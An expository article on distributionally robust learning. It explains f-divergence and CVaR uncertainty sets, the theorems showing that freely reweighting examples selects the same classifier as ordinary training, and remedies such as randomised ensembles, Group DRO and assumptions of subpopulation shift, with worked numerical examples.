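# Restricting distributionally robust learning to subpopulation shift

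## Training for a test distribution that may differ from the training distribution

Distributionally robust learning trains a predictive model for the worst of several possible test distributions, rather than for the one that produced the training data. The approach comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should buy if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. A similar uncertainty arises in machine learning when a model is put into use, because the training sample may be biased or conditions may have changed since it was collected.

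A shift can greatly hurt a model's performance even when only the proportions of groups in the data change. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated four groups. Two of them each made up 45% of the training data and the other two 5% each, but all four were equally common at test time. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst one.

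The usefulness of distributionally robust learning depends heavily on which test distributions the modeller chooses to guard against. The method can be useless if they include every reweighting of the training examples. The main remedy is to allow only new mixtures of subpopulations already in the training data, or a single subpopulation that is large enough.

### Risk and loss

A training example is a pair $(x, y)$, an input and its correct label. Write $p$ for the distribution of such pairs in training, $g_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. The *risk* of the model is its expected loss:

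$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

Because $p$ is unknown, ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples. This average is a sensible proxy for test performance as long as the test data also come from $p$.

For a classifier, the loss people usually care about is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. This loss is hard to train on because a small change in $\theta$ usually leaves it unchanged, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate loss* instead. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two possible labels, a probability of 0.4 for the correct one gives a cross-entropy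 of 0.92 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, although the 0-1 loss is 1 in both cases. The model is therefore trained on one loss and tested on another. This mismatch is mostly harmless in ordinary training, but Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, trace part of the trouble with reweighting to it.

### A game against an imagined opponent

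Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single distribution $p$ with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Q}$, which holds all the test distributions against which the model should have protection. Training then means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(g_\theta(x), y)\right],$$

where "sup" is, for practical purposes, the maximum. It is easiest to read from the inside out. For any given model, an adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ under which that model does worst. The learner, expecting this, picks the model whose worst case is mildest. The adversary is only a device, a stand-in for ignorance about the test data.

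Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the trained model's risk under any $Q$ in the set $\mathcal{Q}$ is at most the worst-case risk, and that no other model has a smaller bound of this kind. There is no bound for distributions outside the set. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $p$, the game reduces to minimising the ordinary risk.

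### From a ball of distributions to weights on examples

A popular way to build $\mathcal{Q}$ is to take every distribution that lies close enough to $p$. One family of measures of closeness is the *f-divergences*. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and define

$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right].$$

The f-divergence $D_f(q \,\|\, p)$ is zero when $q = p$. The f-divergence ball of radius $\delta$ around $p$ contains every $q$ that satisfies $D_f(q \,\|\, p) \le \delta$ and puts no probability where $p$ has none.

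Now write $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int q\,\ell = \int p\,\frac{q}{p}\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell],$$

so shifting the distribution is the same thing as putting a weight on each example. Because $q$ is a probability distribution, the weights cannot be negative and must average to 1, that is, $\mathbb{E}_p[r] = 1$. Membership of the ball becomes $\mathbb{E}_p[f(r)] \le \delta$. Hu and colleagues use this form throughout. On a training set the expectations become averages, and the adversary chooses weights $r_1, \dots, r_N$ to make $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i \ell_i$ as large as possible. Nothing ties the weight of one example to the weight of any other, and this is what *free reweighting* means.

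Two common choices of $f$ are $f(r) = r \log r$, which gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, which gives the Pearson divergence. Suppose the adversary discards half of the examples and doubles the weight of the rest. This shift has a KL divergence of $\frac12 \cdot 2\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and a Pearson divergence of 1, so both balls exclude it at $\delta = 0.5$, the radius in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Radii from different papers are not always directly comparable. For example, Duchi and Namkoong multiply the Pearson divergence by ½, as do Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

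Suppose a model has losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on five training examples, so the average is 4 and the variance is 10. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the worst-case risk over the Pearson ball is the average plus $\sqrt{\delta \cdot \text{variance}}$, provided that the weights that achieve it are not negative. With $\delta = 0.5$, this risk is $4 + \sqrt{5} \approx 6.2$, and the weights are roughly 0.33, 0.55, 0.78, 1 and 2.34. Any weights $r$ that satisfy the Pearson constraint also satisfy the KL constraint of the same radius, because $\log r \le r - 1$ and the weights average to 1. The KL ball is larger, and its worst-case risk is about 7.5.

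### Capping the weights: CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ replaces the divergence with a direct cap on the weights, $r \le 1/\alpha$. In the notation of Levy and colleagues, no training example may receive a probability above $1/(\alpha N)$. The adversary does best by assigning this maximum to the examples with the largest losses until the probabilities sum to one, which gives the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

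The cap also explains why CVaR matters for subpopulations. If $q \le p/\alpha$ everywhere, then $p - \alpha q$ is never negative, so $p$ is a mixture of $q$, with weight $\alpha$, and some other distribution. This means $q$ could be the distribution of a subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training data. Duchi and Namkoong therefore describe CVaR as the expected loss on the worst subpopulation of size at least $\alpha$.

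For the same five losses with $\alpha = 0.4$, the cap is 2.5, so the adversary gives weight 2.5 to each of the losses 10 and 4 and nothing to the others. The CVaR is $(25 + 10)/5 = 7$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the cap is 3.33. The adversary gives 3.33 of the total weight of 5 to the loss of 10 and the remaining 1.67 to the loss of 4, so the CVaR is 8.

There is also a dual formula, which turns the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation over one number $\eta$:

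$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \eta)_+ \right\}, \qquad (a)_+ = \max\{a, 0\}.$$

To see why, note that for any permitted weights and any $\eta$

$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \frac1N\sum_i r_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+,$$

because dropping the negative terms and raising every weight to the cap can only increase the sum. The two sides meet when $\eta$ sits at the edge of the worst fraction. For the five losses and $\alpha = 0.4$, $\eta = 4$ gives $4 + 6/2 = 7$, while $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 5$ both give 7.5. The minimum is 7, as before.

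In practice, this makes training a single minimisation over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, which Levy and colleagues note is an ERM problem with one extra parameter. The formula also doesn't require the losses to be continuously distributed, as Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and the losses on a finite training set never are. Some authors label the level the other way round, so $\alpha = 0.4$ here would be 0.6 in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026).

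### Mixtures of subpopulations, and other kinds of shift

So far each example has had a weight of its own. Suppose instead that the data fall into groups $g = 1, \dots, K$, each with its own distribution $P_g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define *subpopulation shift* as a move from one mixture of the groups to another:

$$p = \sum_g \pi_g P_g \quad\longrightarrow\quad q = \sum_g \pi'_g P_g.$$

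Subpopulation shift changes each group's share of the data but leaves the distribution within each group the same, an assumption also known as latent prior change. A group may be defined by a label, an attribute such as a patient's age band, or a combination of the two. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, moving to equal shares gives each majority-group example a weight of $25/45 \approx 0.56$ and each minority-group example a weight of $25/5 = 5$. Four weights, one per group, describe the whole shift, regardless of the number of examples.

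*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets this kind of shift beside three others, each of which changes one factor of the joint distribution:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each input is, $p(x)$ | how labels depend on inputs, $p(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift | how common each label is, $p(y)$ | what the inputs with a given label look like, $p(x \mid y)$ |
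| Concept shift | how labels depend on inputs, $p(y \mid x)$ | how common each input is, $p(x)$ |
| Subpopulation shift | the group shares, $\pi_g$ | the distribution inside each group, $P_g$ |

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then must label cartoons. The inputs look different, but what counts as a cat or a dog stays the same. Label shift would occur if a disease became more common while its symptoms stayed the same.

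Subpopulation shift overlaps with other categories of shift. If the groups are the labels, it is label shift, and if the input alone reveals the group, it is a case of covariate shift. Otherwise, changing the groups' proportions can change the correct prediction for a given input. Suppose a certain set of symptoms is equally common at two clinics, but 90% of the patients who have it are ill at the first clinic and only 10% at the second. If the first clinic supplies 90% of the training data, the probability of illness given those symptoms is 0.82. If the clinics contribute equally at test time, it is 0.5, although neither clinic has changed. This flexibility is useful because *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes almost all real shifts as unknown blends of covariate, label and concept shift. But changing the proportions can capture such a blend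 only if the groups differ in the relevant way.

Reweighting also cannot add a kind of example that the training set lacks, such as cartoons. If an attribute absent from training appears at test time, Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate type of shift, which they call attribute generalisation.

*Wasserstein sets* do allow new inputs. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance reflects the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work depends on how far each grain travels. A Wasserstein ball around the training data therefore includes distributions in which every image differs slightly from a training image. Hu and colleagues connect such sets with protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Changing the group shares from 45/45/5/5 to equal shares, however,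 means moving 40% of the sand from the majority groups to the minority ones. If the groups lie far apart, a ball sized for tiny alterations will not contain the result.

### Why a lower worst-case risk can mean nothing

For a fixed model, shrinking the uncertainty set can never raise the worst-case risk. Let $\mathcal{Q}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{Q}_2$. Every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_1$ is also in $\mathcal{Q}_2$, so the model's risk under it is at most the supremum over $\mathcal{Q}_2$, and hence

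$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_1} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_2} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

Shrinking the set of test distributions cannot raise the worst-case loss, even when the model is retrained for the smaller set. The worst-case loss of the best model for the larger set is no higher on the smaller set, and the best model for the smaller set does at least as well.

The model with the five losses shows that CVaR can fall without any change in the model's predictions. Its CVaR is 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 8 at $\alpha = 0.3$, 7 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 4 at $\alpha = 1$, where the set contains only the training distribution. The value falls because a larger $\alpha$ covers fewer subpopulations. The 7 is a guarantee for subpopulations that make up at least 40% of the data, but the loss could still be 8 on one that makes up 30%.

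Two models' worst-case losses are therefore comparable only over the same set of distributions, and a lower worst-case loss does not justify choosing a smaller set. A smaller set may be justified if the excluded distributions could not plausibly occur, or if training against it produces a different model that does better on the remaining distributions. The second reason matters particularly for classifiers, because unrestricted reweighting can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

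## Why free reweighting of examples is too pessimistic

People mean different things when they call free reweighting "too pessimistic". Hu and colleagues mainly mean that the robust objective selects the same classifier as ordinary training. "Pessimistic" is a slightly odd word for this, since the resulting classifier is no more cautious than the ordinary one.

Another complaint is that the worst case consists of noise. An adversary who may weight every example separately puts the weight on high losses, which often come from wrong labels or abnormal inputs. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) gives this as the reason f-divergence methods may fail when the training data contain outliers as well as shifting subpopulations. Suppose a model gives the true answer in all of 1,000 cases, but 20 of the cases carry wrong labels. Under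 zero-one loss, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ is 1, because the worst 2% of cases are the mislabelled ones. Training the model to reduce that loss would make it less accurate by fitting it to the wrong labels.

The bound can also lie far above any risk the model will plausibly face. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, because its mistakes fill the worst tenth of the data. The bound is correct, but only a test set made up entirely of the model's mistakes would reach it. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) notes more generally that worst-case methods tend to overcompensate for rare events.

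These faults can occur separately. A loose bound does little harm if the model that minimises it is good, and cleaning the labels removes noise without changing which classifier the objective selects. The unchanged classifier is the most basic of the three problems, because its proof holds for perfectly clean data and for a ball of any radius.

### An example with two classifiers

Two classifiers label 1,000 cases, of which 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority. Classifier A makes 50 errors, all in the minority. Classifier B makes 54 errors in the majority and 6 in the minority. A misclassifies half of the minority, while B misclassifies 6% of each group, so anyone worried about a shift towards the minority would choose B.

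Ordinary training ranks A first, since 50 errors are fewer than 60. Free reweighting does the same. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 100 cases. For A these are its 50 errors and 50 correct answers, which gives 0.5. For B they are its 60 errors and 40 correct answers, which gives 0.6. The f-divergence balls produce the same order:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
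| Errors among the 900 majority cases | 0 | 54 |
| Errors among the 100 minority cases | 50 | 6 |
| Error rate on all cases | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Worst-case risk, Pearson ball, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Worst-case risk, KL ball, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Against A, the adversary can choose the 50 correct answers from the other half of the minority. The worst distribution may therefore be the minority group itself, and 0.5 is a risk that could really arise. Against B, the adversary collects 54 majority cases and 6 minority cases whose only common feature is that B gets them wrong. The uncertainty set also contains the minority group, but B's risk on it is only 0.06, so the adversary does not choose it. The score of 0.6 is ten times B's risk on either group.

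### The proof for CVaR

The argument requires three premises: the modeller evaluates the classifier by 0-1 loss, the classifier is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input), and the adversary may choose a separate weight for each example.

The loss on every example is then exactly 0 or 1. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate. Under CVaR no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the weights must average to 1. If $e \ge \alpha$, the errors can absorb all of the weight, and the weighted loss is 1. If $e < \alpha$, the adversary gives every error the maximum weight $1/\alpha$, which contributes $e/\alpha$, and must spend the rest on correct answers, which contribute nothing. Hence

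$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the classifier only through its error rate $e$. It never falls as $e$ rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If that error rate is below $\alpha$, any classifier with more errors has a strictly higher CVaR, so the two criteria have the same minimisers. Otherwise every available classifier has a CVaR of 1, as A and B do at $\alpha = 0.05$, and CVaR does not distinguish between them.

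Zhai and colleagues conclude that no deterministic learning method can beat ordinary training on this measure. "Ordinary training" here has to mean minimising the 0-1 loss itself, which practitioners rarely do.

### The same result for every f-divergence

Hu and colleagues had already proved a more general version. Write $R(\theta)$ for the ordinary risk and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the adversarial risk, the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball of radius $\delta > 0$. Their Theorem 1 concerns the 0-1 loss. For any two parameter settings, if $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

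$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$, any classifier with at least as many errors as $\theta_1$ also has an adversarial risk of 1. The theorem holds for the true distribution and for averages over a finite sample.

The proof first shows that the adversary gains nothing by giving different errors different weights. If it replaces the weights on the errors by their average, and does the same for the correct answers, the weighted loss stays the same and, because $f$ is convex, the divergence cannot increase. The adversary therefore needs only two numbers, a weight $r_1$ for errors and a weight $r_0$ for correct answers, with $(1-e)r_0 + e r_1 = 1$. It maximises $e r_1$, so the worst-case loss again depends on the classifier only through $e$.

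We still need to show that more errors mean a higher adversarial risk. Suppose the adversary can raise one classifier's error rate from $e$ to $s < 1$, and a second classifier has a higher error rate $e' > e$. If $e' \ge s$, reweighting raises the second classifier's error rate further above $s$. If $e' < s$, moving from $e'$ to $s$ takes a smaller shift than moving from $e$ to $s$, so the adversary has some of its radius left and can raise the error rate above $s$.

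For the Pearson ball one can write the result out. The variance of a 0-1 loss is $e(1-e)$, so the adversarial risk is

$$e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1 at $e = 1/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.5$ this happens at an error rate of 67%. For the KL ball of the same radius it happens at $e^{-0.5}$, or 61% (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). Classifiers that bad are rare, so ties are much less of an issue for these balls than for CVaR with a small $\alpha$.

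One practical consequence is that choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, by adversarial 0-1 risk on held-out data amounts to choosing them by plain accuracy on the same data. The modeller may believe that validation checks for robustness when it measures only accuracy.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends this result beyond distributionally robust learning to several other families of criteria, including quantiles of the loss and the tilted risk $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma \ell}]$ with $\gamma > 0$, which emphasises large losses. The 0-1 loss takes only two values, so the error rate determines its entire distribution. Any criterion that rises with the error rate must therefore rank classifiers in the same order as the error rate does.

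### Training on a surrogate with unlimited data

Practitioners train on a surrogate loss, so Theorem 1 does not settle what robust training will produce. Theorem 2 addresses an idealised version of that question, in which the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can use any measurable function (in practice, any function) as its model. The theorem also requires $f$ to be differentiable and the surrogate to be *classification-calibrated*, meaning that minimising its ordinary risk over all functions yields the *Bayes classifier*, which picks the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest possible error rate. The loss must also treat the classes alike or, with two classes, depend only on the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the true label, $+1$ or $-1$. Cross-entropy and the logistic, hinge and exponential losses all qualify.

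Under these conditions, robust training also produces the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, except possibly on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight. The robust objective does not determine the prediction on those inputs, but at least one robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere. With the KL divergence and a bounded loss, every weight is positive, so all robust solutions agree with the Bayes classifier.

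The proof is by contradiction, as a medical example illustrates. Suppose that 70% of the patients with certain symptoms are ill, but the robust model predicts that they are healthy. This prediction can only be best under the adversary's distribution if the adversary has given the healthy patients more total weight than the ill ones. But the model already does well on the healthy patients, so moving a little weight from them to the ill patients would raise its loss. This would also make the weights more equal, which keeps the distribution inside the ball. The adversary's distribution was therefore not the worst one. Free reweighting can make the model less confident that these patients are ill, but it cannot make "healthy" the better prediction.

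A shift in subpopulations can easily do so. In the earlier example of two clinics, the Bayes classifier classifies every patient with the symptoms as ill, because most of the training data came from the first clinic, where most such patients are ill. If every test patient came from the second clinic, it would misclassify 90% of those with the symptoms.

Gupta, Suggala and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles*, extend the two-class result to uncertainty sets with several convex constraints at once. Adding constraints therefore does not help if each one depends only on the sizes of the weights and not on which examples carry them. They add that the equivalence no longer holds for finite samples, where a worst-case objective might still help a learner find a good classifier. This caveat is fair because Theorem 2 ignores limited data and a limited choice of models,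 the two things that make learning hard.

### Training on a surrogate with real data

Theorem 3 covers finite samples and practically any model whose output is a single number, including a neural network. It relies on the idea of a *steeper* loss. A loss $\tilde\ell$ is steeper than $\ell$ if

$$\frac{\partial \tilde\ell(\hat y, y)}{\partial \hat y} = h\big(\ell(\hat y, y)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell(\hat y, y)}{\partial \hat y}$$

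for some non-negative, non-constant function $h$ that never decreases. In words, $\tilde\ell$ has the slope of $\ell$ multiplied by a factor that grows with the loss. The exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, is steeper than the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, with $h(\ell) = e^{\ell}$.

A *stationary point* is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Let $\theta^*$ be a stationary point of robust training with a differentiable loss $\ell$. According to Theorem 3, $\theta^*$ is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss $\tilde\ell$.

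At $\theta^*$, the adversary's weight on each example is a non-decreasing function of that example's loss, because otherwise the adversary could increase the reweighted average loss by swapping the weights of two examples. Multiplying the slope of $\ell$ by this function gives the slope of a steeper loss, whose unweighted average has the same gradient at $\theta^*$ as the reweighted average of $\ell$.

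With the KL divergence, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where the radius determines $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\ell$ is the logistic loss, the steeper loss is the exponential loss, up to a constant. At a margin of 0, the slope has magnitude 0.5 under the logistic loss and 1 under the exponential loss. For a confident mistake, with a margin of $-4$, the magnitudes are 0.98 and 54.6. One badly mislabelled example can therefore outweigh dozens of borderline ones, which makes the steeper loss more sensitive to label noise.

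Theorem 3 does not imply that robust training and ordinary training with the original loss end at the same parameters. The steeper loss depends on the data, the radius and $\theta^*$, so it can't be written down in advance and used to avoid robust training. Robust training and ordinary training with the steeper loss share a stationary point, but their best solutions may differ unless the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters. In that case, the stationary point is a global minimum of both problems.

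The theorem does show that robust training of a binary classifier amounts to ordinary training with another surrogate loss. Hu and colleagues prove that this surrogate is still classification-calibrated if $\ell$ is a convex, calibrated margin loss and $h$ is positive at a margin of 0. The condition on $h$ always holds for the KL divergence. Both losses are therefore surrogates for the same quantity, the error rate on the training distribution. The new loss may well be less effective at reducing it, since free reweighting usually gave a higher error rate than ordinary training in their experiments, perhaps because of outliers.

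### When the loss is not 0 or 1

The result has a different meaning in regression, where a model can use squared error in both training and testing, so robustness in the training loss is robustness in the loss that matters. Suppose the target is 0 in 90 cases and 1 in 10, and the model can only predict a single constant. Ordinary training predicts 0.1, with an average squared error of 0.09. Minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 0.5, which lowers the average loss over the worst fifth of the cases from 0.41 to 0.25 but raises the overall average to 0.25. The robust objective has produced a different model that is better in the tail. This is useful if the ten cases are a neglected subpopulation, but if they are recording errors, moving the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 has no benefit.

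Average cost and CVaR can also disagree in classification if mistakes have different costs. Suppose a missed illness costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1. Among 1,000 patients, a classifier whose only mistakes are 10 missed illnesses has an average cost of 0.05, and one whose only mistakes are 60 false alarms has an average cost of 0.06. At $\alpha = 0.01$, however, the first has a CVaR of 5 and the second has a CVaR of 1.

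Even when all errors count equally, a surrogate can break the equivalence during training if the model is limited. Holland gives a small example with three kinds of input and two candidate models that always give opposite answers. Two ordinary kinds of input make up 90% of the data, and an outlying kind makes up the other 10%. The first model has a margin of 2 on the ordinary inputs and $-4$ on the outlier, so its error rate is 10%. The second has margins of $-2$ and 4, so its error rate is 90%. The average logistic loss is 0.52 for the first model and 1.92 for the second, so ordinary training picks the first. But CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 4.02 for the first and 2.13 for the second, so robust training picks the second, despite its higher error rate.

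This explains how the theorems can hold despite reports that tail-sensitive training helps in practice. Holland mentions that the tilted risk has worked well on data with unbalanced classes, and sees no conflict because real models have limited capacity and real optimisers rarely find the global minimum. Both facts mean that tail-sensitive training could produce a different classifier, but neither is a reason to expect a better one.

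His own experiments suggest that these methods often differ little from ordinary training when accuracy guides the choice of settings. He trained networks on four image datasets with CVaR, an f-divergence method and the tilted risk, tried ten strengths of each, and kept the strength with the best validation accuracy. The selected strength for the tilted risk was zero, which is ordinary training, in every trial on every dataset. For the f-divergence method it was zero in every trial on two of the four datasets. The selected CVaR settings still put moderate emphasis on the tail, but test accuracy was essentially the same for all methods. By Theorem 1, selecting by adversarial 0-1 risk on the validation data would have made no difference unless that risk had reached 1.

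People also train some models, such as sets of if-then rules, directly on the 0-1 loss. *Obtaining Explainable Classification Models using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) warns that the robust objective can work poorly for rule sets because this loss takes only two values.

### Randomised classifiers

Zhai and colleagues keep the 0-1 loss and the free weights but let the classifier randomize its predictions. For each new input, it draws one of several base models with fixed probabilities and uses that model's prediction. The expected loss on an example can then be any number between 0 and 1, so the adversary no longer faces a set of outright errors. The adversary must fix the weights before the draw, because if it knew which model was drawn, it would face a deterministic classifier again.

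Their example has five models, each with 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every case. No two models fail on the same case, so their errors together cover half of the data. On that half, a randomly drawn model is wrong one time in five. Drawing a model at random therefore gives a CVaR of 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 1 for any single model, although average accuracy is still 90%. The advantage shrinks as $\alpha$ grows and disappears at $\alpha = 0.5$, where both scores are 0.2.

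More generally, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same error rate $e$. No weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, so the weighted loss is at most $e/\alpha$. It also cannot exceed 1, so the CVaR is at most $\min\{1, e/\alpha\}$. A deterministic classifier always attains this bound.

However, a majority vote of the five models would also be right about every case, and it is deterministic, so the example is weaker evidence for randomness than it looks. Gupta and colleagues regard a deterministic ensemble as the real goal and the random draw as an easier version of the problem. With two classes, the vote can be wrong about a case only if at least half of the voting weight is wrong, and then the random draw has an expected loss of at least ½ on that case. The worst-case risk of the vote is therefore at most twice that of the draw.

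A randomised classifier can also have a low CVaR without being accurate. In a two-class problem, tossing a fair coin for every case gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each, and so a CVaR of 0.5 at every level. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this equals the CVaR of classifier A, which is right 95% of the time, and is lower than that of classifier B.

To train a useful ensemble, Zhai and colleagues adapt boosting, a family of methods that train models one after another and give more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, works in two stages:

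1. It trains a series of base models. Before each round it sets the weight of example $i$ in proportion to $\exp(\eta \sum_s \ell_i^s)$, where the sum counts how many earlier models failed on that example and $\eta$ is a step size.
2. It solves a linear program on validation data to find the drawing probabilities with the lowest CVaR at the chosen $\alpha$.

Only the second stage depends on $\alpha$, so a user who changes the level need not train the models again.

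They tested the method on COMPAS (a table of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending), CelebA (photographs of celebrities, classified as blond or not), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They compared ensembles of 50 or 100 base models with a single network from ordinary training. At small $\alpha$, the ensemble had a much lower test CVaR on all four datasets. At large $\alpha$, the two were nearly equal because the linear program put almost all of the probability on the first base model, which came from ordinary training. The results varied little over five random seeds.

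Zhai and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the ensemble does better in the tail than any deterministic model could. Their proof is about the exact minimiser of the 0-1 loss on given data, but they trained the networks with cross-entropy and compared them on new data. Another deterministic network could have had a lower test CVaR than the one they trained.

The ensembles also have drawbacks. Zhai and colleagues observe that they improve tail performance by lowering accuracy on majority samples. With 30 base models, training takes three to six times as long as ordinary training, even though each model starts from a partly trained one. People can also exploit a random decision by asking again. Suppose a bank should refuse a credit applicant, but one in five of its models would approve. If the bank draws a model at random for each application, the applicant has a 67% chance of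 at least one approval in five attempts.

Randomisation also does not make the worst case more realistic. The adversary can still pick out the hardest examples individually, including mislabelled ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to outliers and note that the model with the lowest CVaR does not necessarily have the lowest risk on the worst real group.

### Tying the weights together

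Hu and colleagues say their theorems hold because the weights of different examples are "not tied together". Each proof relies on this freedom when the adversary singles out the errors, swaps the weights of two examples, or moves weight from healthy patients to ill ones with the same symptoms.

Now suppose the adversary must give all cases in the same group, minority or majority, the same weight. To upweight B's 54 majority errors, it must also upweight the 846 majority cases that B gets right. B's error rate is 6% in both groups, so its risk is 0.06 whatever the weights. Against A, the adversary can put all the weight on the minority, which the cap of 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ just allows, so A's risk is still 0.5. The ranking reverses, although the loss is still 0-1 and both classifiers are deterministic. Hu and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind.

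With a restriction like this, the robust and ordinary criteria can lead to different classifiers. Holland notes that they may still lead to the same one, and they will if one classifier has the lowest error rate in every group.

Experiments by Gupta and colleagues allow a rough comparison between free and restricted weights. They trained single networks in three ways: ordinarily, with free reweighting inside a Pearson ball, and with Group DRO, which minimises the highest risk among known groups. For the image datasets, the groups were the classes; for COMPAS, they were four combinations of race and gender. The table gives the percentage error rate on the worst group.

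| Training method | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unbalanced classes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 66.0 |
| Free reweighting | 33.7 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 32.2 | 21.7 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

Free reweighting helped somewhat on three of the four datasets, so it can still have some value for real networks trained on a surrogate loss, despite the theorems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 small classes, it barely helped, while Group DRO cut the worst error rate by nine percentage points. The two robust methods differed in average error by at most 0.3 percentage points. The comparison favours Group DRO because it used the same groups on which Gupta and colleagues evaluated it.

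## Assuming that only the proportions of known groups change

Hu and colleagues tie the weights of different examples together by assuming latent prior change. Let $z$ be the group to which an example belongs. The assumption is that

$$q(x, y \mid z) = p(x, y \mid z) \quad \text{for every } z, \qquad \text{while } q(z) \text{ may differ from } p(z).$$

Each example is generated by drawing a group with some probability, then drawing an input and a label from that group's distribution. Training requires knowing every example's group, but the model does not take the group as an input, so the group is not needed at test time.

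### Where the assumption comes from

This assumption predates its use in robust learning. Storkey and Sugiyama (2007) discussed it alongside covariate shift and label shift in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*. Label shift, also called class-prior change, is the special case in which the groups are the labels.

Storkey and Sugiyama argue that latent prior change could cover most shifts, because $z$ can stand for whatever structure the modeller knows about. But how much this assumption restricts the possible shifts depends on the choice of groups. It rules out nothing if every example is its own group, since any reweighting then counts as a change in proportions, and it rules out every shift if all the data form one group.

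Storkey and Sugiyama used unlabelled inputs from the test distribution to infer how the proportions had changed, rather than preparing for a worst case. In one experiment, they predicted the fuel consumption of cars after training on cars from one place of origin and testing on cars from two others. Compared with a standard regression method that ignored the shift, their method cut the standardised squared error from 1.19 to 0.60 for one origin and from 0.90 to 0.57 for the other.

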